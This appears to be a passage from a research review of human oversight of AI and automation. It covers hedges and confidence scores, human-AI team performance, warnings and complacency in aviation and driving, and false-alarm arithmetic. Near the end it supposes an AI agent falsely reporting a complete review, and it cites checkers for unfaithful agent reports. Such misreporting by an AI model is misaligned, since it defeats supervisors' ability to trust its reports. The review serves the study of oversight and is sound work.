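Poelitz and colleagues tested hedged wording separately from the quality of the signal behind it. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person saw the target pattern and GPT-4.1 saw 24 similar pieces. The person described a piece and the model chose one, but the person could not see the choice. The model often just repeated the description, so the ambiguity in a phrase like "the pink piece" could go unnoticed.

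The researchers showed these recordings to 210 people, divided into five groups of 41 to 43. Participants judged whether the AI had chosen the right piece and whether they would accept its move. About 36% of the moves were right.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| A precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
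| The description, with hedges placed only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| The description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
| The original message and the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

People who saw only the original messages could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding a precise description reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and hardly changed acceptance of right ones. Participants could compare the description with the piece they had asked for. The description contained no warning and did not make the AI seem less confident.

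Hedges helped further when researchers who knew the answers placed them on about half of the wrong moves. In 100 moves like these, people would accept about 50 wrong moves with the original messages. With the description and these hedges, they would accept about 23 wrong moves, but also about two fewer right ones. The further reduction from adding the hedges to the description was large but only just statistically significant.

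No real system can place hedges this way, because doing so requires knowing which answers are wrong. For a more realistic version, the researchers asked the AI to divide its probability among the 24 pieces, and they added a hedge whenever the probability was spread widely enough. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, which is little better than chance because most of the moves were wrong.

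Participants then accepted only 49% of the right moves that carried a hedge, compared with 87% when they saw the same moves without it. They also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that had no hedge, 62% instead of 56%, perhaps because the missing warning reassured them. These two comparisons are only descriptive. The overall loss of discernment compared with the description alone was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of a benefit.

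The AI's uncertainty was a poor guide partly because it barely changed when the researchers added pieces similar to the target, even though the error rate rose from 19% to 50%. The AI often moved its highest probability to one of the similar pieces instead of spreading it among them, so it could choose the wrong piece almost as confidently as the right one.

Asking a question would often have been better than hedging, because the person could then have described the piece more precisely. The models rarely asked for clarification. In tests with images, GPT-4.1 did so on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and the newer GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. Participants in the human study judged recorded moves and couldn't affect the outcome, so people working with a live system might behave differently.

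### Learning to read a bad score

People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they find out which answers were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and the AI's confidence in that judgement. Participants decided whether the AI was right and immediately found out the answer. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

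The AI was correct half the time. For some participants, its confidence scores roughly matched its accuracy, while for others they were too high, too low or reversed, with lower confidence for correct answers. The best rule was to accept answers with confidence above 50% when the scores roughly matched accuracy, and above 75% when they were too high.

| AI's confidence | Judged correctly, first 10 trials | Judged correctly, last 10 trials |
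|---|---|---|
| About right | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, people did as well with confidence scores that were too high or too low as with scores that were roughly accurate. With roughly accurate scores, they went from accepting 72% of correct answers and 48% of wrong ones to accepting 90% of correct answers and 18% of wrong ones. The gap between the two rates tripled, from 24 to 72 percentage points.

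Participants found reversed scores much harder to use. At first, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Most learned to distrust high confidence, but in the last 20 trials 44% were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

These results support the idea that poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. In all four groups, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and someone who used them ideally would have judged 97% of answers correctly. Scores from real language models are much less informative. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

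Noise in a model's confidence scores limits what users can learn from them. If real scores followed the same bell-shaped distributions as in Li and Steyvers' experiment, and half the answers were right, even an ideal user would correctly judge whether an answer was right only about 64% to 77% of the time. Users would probably also take longer to learn the right cut-off for trusting an answer, because feedback is less consistent when scores are noisy.

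### Do people and AI do better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined results from experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences between these conditions in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that they could combine results from different tasks. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to find and analyse more recent experiments with generative AI.

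| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI help made people better at the task, but the pair did worse than the better of the two did alone. If performance follows a bell curve, a g of −0.35 puts the average pair at about the 36th percentile of the better one's results. For example, a person who gets 70% of cases right alone might get 85% right with help from a model that gets 90% right alone.

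The 2024 analysis found gains when people were better than the AI alone and losses when the AI was better. This is a problem for human oversight of a very accurate model, because a less accurate reviewer may introduce more errors than they correct. These results alone don't justify removing the reviewer, because the averages cover many different tasks and an organisation may need a person to take responsibility for a decision. A reviewer can also help by checking only the cases where people outperform the model. In the breast-screening simulation, a radiologist and a model sharing cases this way did better than either alone.

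The newer analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comparison was exploratory. Its main result is also limited because only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that tested the AI alone, and the researchers checked the AI agents' work on just 30 papers at each step.

### Most experiments gave people little chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 analysis is too pessimistic. They re-examined its 74 studies and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. A typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 trials. Participants therefore had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable or when they were better than it.

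In studies with feedback, a person and a model together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). In studies without feedback, they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither effect was clearly different from zero, and the evidence that feedback made a difference was tentative.

The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its advice. The estimate was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes whether to believe them. But only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. None of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

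The argument is plausible given how quickly Li and Steyvers' participants learned, but their experiment had no group without feedback either. A stronger test would randomly give feedback to only some people, on a task where they know things the model doesn't. It could also vary how long they have to check. None of the experiments on displayed confidence described here did that, so the value of extra time remains uncertain.

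Outside the laboratory, people often don't learn whether an answer was right, or learn it only years later. Operators could train users on past cases with known answers. Li and Steyvers' experiment took a median of about nine minutes, so a short practice session may be worth trying before users rely on a new confidence score. Users would need to practise again if an update changed what the score meant.

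## Do warnings help supervisors who watch an automated system for hours?

Warnings usually help supervisors respond to a failure, especially if given several seconds in advance. But most of the evidence comes from experiments that lasted minutes and included many failures. Supervising a system for hours differs from judging single answers because failures are rare, attention drifts, and people who keep checking and finding nothing wrong learn to check less.

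### Complacency and bias

Suppose a supervisor checks one output every 30 seconds. If 1% of outputs are wrong, an error appears about every 50 minutes. If 0.1% are wrong, an error appears about every eight hours, so a whole shift could pass without one.

The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not sustain attention efficiently for hours. It adds that people who operate systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. These problems may be partly separate, because in the experiment reported in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, the amount of mind wandering did not depend on the automation's reliability.

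Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little. Automation bias means relying on a system's advice instead of looking for other evidence, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem that the system did not flag. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. The review also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. If that is right, the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on a system may achieve little by itself. Participants in Li and Steyvers' study quickly learned when to distrust an AI, but half of the AI's answers were wrong and participants got feedback on every answer.

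*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews research on how operators detect failures, most of it from aviation. In one experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people watched for engine malfunctions while doing other tasks. They detected 70% of the malfunctions when they did the engine task manually and less than 40% when it was automated. The rate for pilots was under 60%. In another experiment, people detected a smaller share of the automation's failures when it was more reliable.

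If supervisors catch a smaller share of errors after a system improves, this can cancel out the benefit of the improvement. If a system gets 2% of cases wrong and its supervisor catches 70% of the errors, 0.6% of all cases end up wrong. If an update halves the error rate to 1% but the supervisor then catches only 40% of the errors, 0.6% of cases still end up wrong.

People sometimes detect failures better when they watch an automated system than when they do the task by hand. Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots land an aircraft simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots missed failures only in the part of the flight control they were handling themselves. Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found the opposite with a simpler task, tracking a moving target. Rouse suggested that manual control helps if it gives direct clues to a failure and leaves enough attention to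 notice them. Landing an aircraft may leave too little attention. Gawron considers Rouse's explanation plausible but describes the research as sparse and contradictory.

### Failures that are hard to see

The studies in Gawron's review agree more that people detect obvious failures sooner. In a 1968 simulator study, Vreuls and colleagues made an autopilot fail during landing approaches. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it steered slowly off course. They missed fewer failures when they had a caution light. Without the light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect that the autopilot had stopped controlling the aircraft and 7.2 seconds to detect that it was steering off course.

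Reaction times can vary widely between faults. Beringer and Harris (1997) tested 24 pilots, who reacted within 5 seconds when a fault rolled the aircraft rapidly to one side. When the instrument that shows the aircraft's tilt slowly drifted from the correct reading, they took between 13 seconds and more than 4 minutes.

Knowing the system helps people notice its faults. Brams, Hooge and colleagues (2018), in *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance*, showed cockpit videos to 24 pilots and 26 people who had never flown. In 12 of the 16 videos, one instrument froze, with no warning. The pilots detected more of these faults than the non-pilots did. But each video lasted only 33 seconds and most contained a fault, so the experiment can't show whether expertise helps people who watch for hours and rarely see one.

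### Silent failures in driving

Researchers can use driving simulators to directly compare failures with and without a warning. In McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, 64 people each made four drives in an automated car that followed other vehicles at 65 miles per hour. After five miles, the vehicle in front either braked or changed lanes, revealing a stalled car. At that moment, some drivers got a sound and a visual message, while others got no warning.

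The warning made no statistically significant difference to how quickly drivers took over or how close they came to a collision, although the median takeover was slower without it in every condition. McDonald and colleagues call this a best case for silent failures, because they had told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused. Each failure also came after less than five minutes of driving, and the danger was visible through the windscreen. The analysis left out the 11 of 256 drives that ended in a crash, which could have hidden some of the harm.

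Alambeigi and McDonald (2023), in *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*, reached a less reassuring conclusion from what appears to be the same experiment. When the automation failed silently, drivers took over only slightly later on average, but they then braked or swerved harder and came closer to a collision. The differences were large enough to matter for safety. Measuring only response time can therefore understate the harm from a missing warning.

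Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, tested only silent failures. Twenty people supervised a simulated car on bends and pulled a lever to take over when its steering went wrong. The researchers varied how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. Their statistical model gives these averages:

| Time until the car would leave the road | Time drivers took to respond | Time left at takeover |
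|---|---|---|
| 2.2 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 4.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 2.0 seconds |

Drivers responded more slowly to gradual failures but still had more time left. They went off the road in only 0.25% of trials. But every 15-second trial included a steering fault, so drivers always had reason to expect one.

Mole and colleagues used the model to predict how other drivers would perform. If a failure would put the car off the road in 2 seconds, drivers would fail to prevent it 1.3% of the time, or 4.4% if they were also doing a memory task. Earlier research suggests that people who don't expect to take over respond about a second later. Mole and colleagues predict that, with this extra delay, the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of failures where it stops turning and drives straight on in their example bends. This is an extrapolation, but it shows that a good result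 from alert, prepared drivers can tell us little about surprised ones.

### Warnings before the failure

A warning can do more if it comes before the failure. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, compared two displays in a simulator where drivers also had a distracting task on a tablet. One was a takeover request that appeared 6 seconds before a failure. The other continuously showed how reliable the automation was, and its reading fell before a failure. Some failures were predictable from the surroundings and others were not. The table shows how many drivers took control before the failure happened:

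| Display | Type of failure | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover request | Unpredictable | 0% | 41% |
| Takeover request | Predictable | 5% | 37% |
| Reliability display | Unpredictable | 0% | 82% |
| Reliability display | Predictable | 18% | 94% |

With no display, drivers took control an average of 1.2 seconds after an unpredictable failure. They took control 0.6 seconds before the failure with the takeover request and 2.7 seconds before it with the reliability display. Their time outside the lane fell from 2.6 to 0.8 seconds with the request and from 2.0 to 0.3 seconds with the reliability display.

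A warning can help even when the driver doesn't take over before the failure. With either display, at least 94% of drivers had their hands on the wheel in time, so most of those who waited were ready. The reliability display also reduced tablet use in the 30 seconds before an unpredictable failure, from about 13 touches to 8.

The reliability display may have done better because it gave drivers more notice, as Hopkins suggests, and not because it showed degrees of reliability. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) found that an interface that showed the automation's limits improved drivers' attention and their awareness of what the automation was doing, but only in some driving situations.

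Both of Hopkins's displays also depend on the car detecting that it is about to fail. A car that misreads a road marking with high confidence would send no request, and its reliability display would stay high. A driver who relied on the display might then react more slowly than one who had never had it.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Real detectors miss errors and also raise false alarms. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A detector catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the right outputs. As a yes-or-no signal it has an AUROC of 0.925, which is better than most of the confidence scores that researchers have measured in language models. If errors become ten times rarer and the detector stays the same, its alarms become much less informative:

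| | 100 errors | 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Right outputs flagged | 495 | about 500 |
| Total alarms | 585 | about 509 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 1.8% |

In general, if a share $r$ of outputs is wrong, and the detector flags a share $s$ of the wrong outputs and a share $f$ of the right ones, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)f}$$

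When errors are rare, nearly all outputs are right, so the false alarm rate $f$ largely determines what share of alarms are real. If errors became ten times rarer, engineers would have to cut $f$ from 5% to about 0.5% to keep that share at 15%. With $f$ still at 5%, catching every error instead of 90% would raise the share only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

As a system improves, a larger share of its alarms can be false. If its errors fall from 100 to 10, the proportion of real alarms drops from about one in 6 or 7 to about one in 57, and the supervisor still has almost as many alarms to check.

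### False alarms and graded alarms

Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, but then it misses more errors. The better threshold depends on how many alarms supervisors check. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 70 of the 100 errors and flags only 50 correct outputs. If supervisors check every alarm, the original threshold is better because it catches 90 errors. But if its 585 alarms are too many and supervisors dismiss half of them at random, they catch only about 45 errors. They would catch 70 by checking all 120 alarms from the stricter threshold.

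A graded alarm avoids having to choose one threshold, because it states how likely a fault is. The same detector could sort its 585 alarms into two grades:

| Alarm | Number | Real errors | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fault likely" | 120 | 70 | 58% |
| "Fault possible" | 465 | 20 | 4% |

A supervisor with time for 120 checks would find 70 errors by starting with the alarms graded as likely faults, compared with about 18 by checking ungraded alarms at random. The benefit depends on how well the detector separates real errors from false alarms. Supervisors might also stop checking the lower grade, which contains 20 of the errors in this example.

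In two experiments, false alarms made people pay more attention in the short term. In a study by Kerstholt and Passenier that Gawron describes, 39 maritime students diagnosed disturbances in a ship's systems. False alarms made them check the systems more often, though they also took longer to solve problems. DEKRA's *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving* reports that after a false alarm, drivers spent about 44% of a ten-minute period watching the road and the car's controls, up from 35%. After a silent error, the figure was 54%.

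These results show that an occasional alarm, even a false one, can bring attention back to the task, but not what happens after hundreds of false alarms over several weeks. The silent error in DEKRA's study also seems to have come after the false alarm, so part of the later increase could be a delayed effect of that alarm.

In Eisemann and colleagues' study of routine breast screening in Germany, software warned radiologists about suspicious scans they had passed as normal. Only 9% of these warnings led to a cancer diagnosis, yet the radiologists changed their assessment after almost half of them. Skilled people can therefore keep responding to warnings that are usually false. It probably helped that the warnings appeared for only about one in 117 women, marked a specific region to check, and concerned a disease that is dangerous to miss.

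### When the AI's advice is wrong

Those warnings helped radiologists catch their own errors, but supervisors also have to catch the AI's. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* explains that clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable and they are juggling several tasks near the end of a shift. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the system labels a case normal. This is a serious problem in screening, where nearly all cases are normal and a wrong "normal" gives nobody a reason to look again.

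Wrong advice can affect even experienced specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. The effect was larger for inexperienced radiologists, whose figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

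The experiment didn't test whether a warning would have prevented these errors. A useful warning would have to appear mainly on wrong suggestions, and one based on the model's confidence might not. It might help more to have radiologists record their own rating before seeing the AI's, so they could compare the two, but this would take more of their time.

### Supervising AI agents

There is little direct evidence on how well people supervise AI agents for hours, or on whether warnings help them. Studies of agents mostly measure what the agents do, or how well another model detects their errors. Research on pilots and drivers is therefore the best available guide, but only some of it is likely to apply.

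The effect of visibility probably applies to AI agents too. An agent that reports a complete review but never opened a file is like an autopilot that has quietly stopped working, because nothing changes that would catch the supervisor's eye. Complacency also seems likely, because it occurs when tasks compete for attention, as they do for a person who runs several agents at once or does other work while an agent runs.

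When errors are rarer, a larger share of any detector's alarms are false. Yang and colleagues' checker for coding agents' work reports was right about 90.9% of the claims it flagged as unfaithful, or about ten real errors for each false alarm. That rate was high partly because false claims were common in those reports. If they became ten times rarer and the checker otherwise worked equally well, only about half of its alarms would be real.

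Response times from driving do not carry over to supervising software agents. A driver may have two seconds to act, and six seconds' notice is enough to grab a steering wheel. Understanding a large change to a program takes longer than that, but a person supervising a coding agent can often pause it and investigate. Pausing may come too late if the agent can delete data or send payments, because it can do lasting harm before anyone reads a warning. Requiring approval before such actions is safer than an alarm afterwards.

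Drivers also have an advantage that many supervisors of agents lack, because they can see the lane and know what the car should be doing without help from the automation. Curry and Gai (1976) divided the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. A driver who notices the car drifting has nearly all the information needed to identify and correct the failure. A supervisor who suspects that an agent's report is wrong may have to read files, run tests and reconstruct what happened. A warning that points to the evidence, such as a list of files the agent didn't open, is therefore likely to help more than a general warning that the agent may be wrong.

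Keeping the supervisor involved may also help. Kerstholt and Passenier gave 30 maritime students one of two diagnostic aids. One made the students enter readings from the faulty systems, while the other diagnosed the fault automatically. Both gave the same advice, but students took more wrong actions with the automatic aid. An agent could ask its supervisor to confirm a key figure from the original source before continuing. Researchers would need to test both this and warnings over full working days, with errors as rare as they are in practice.
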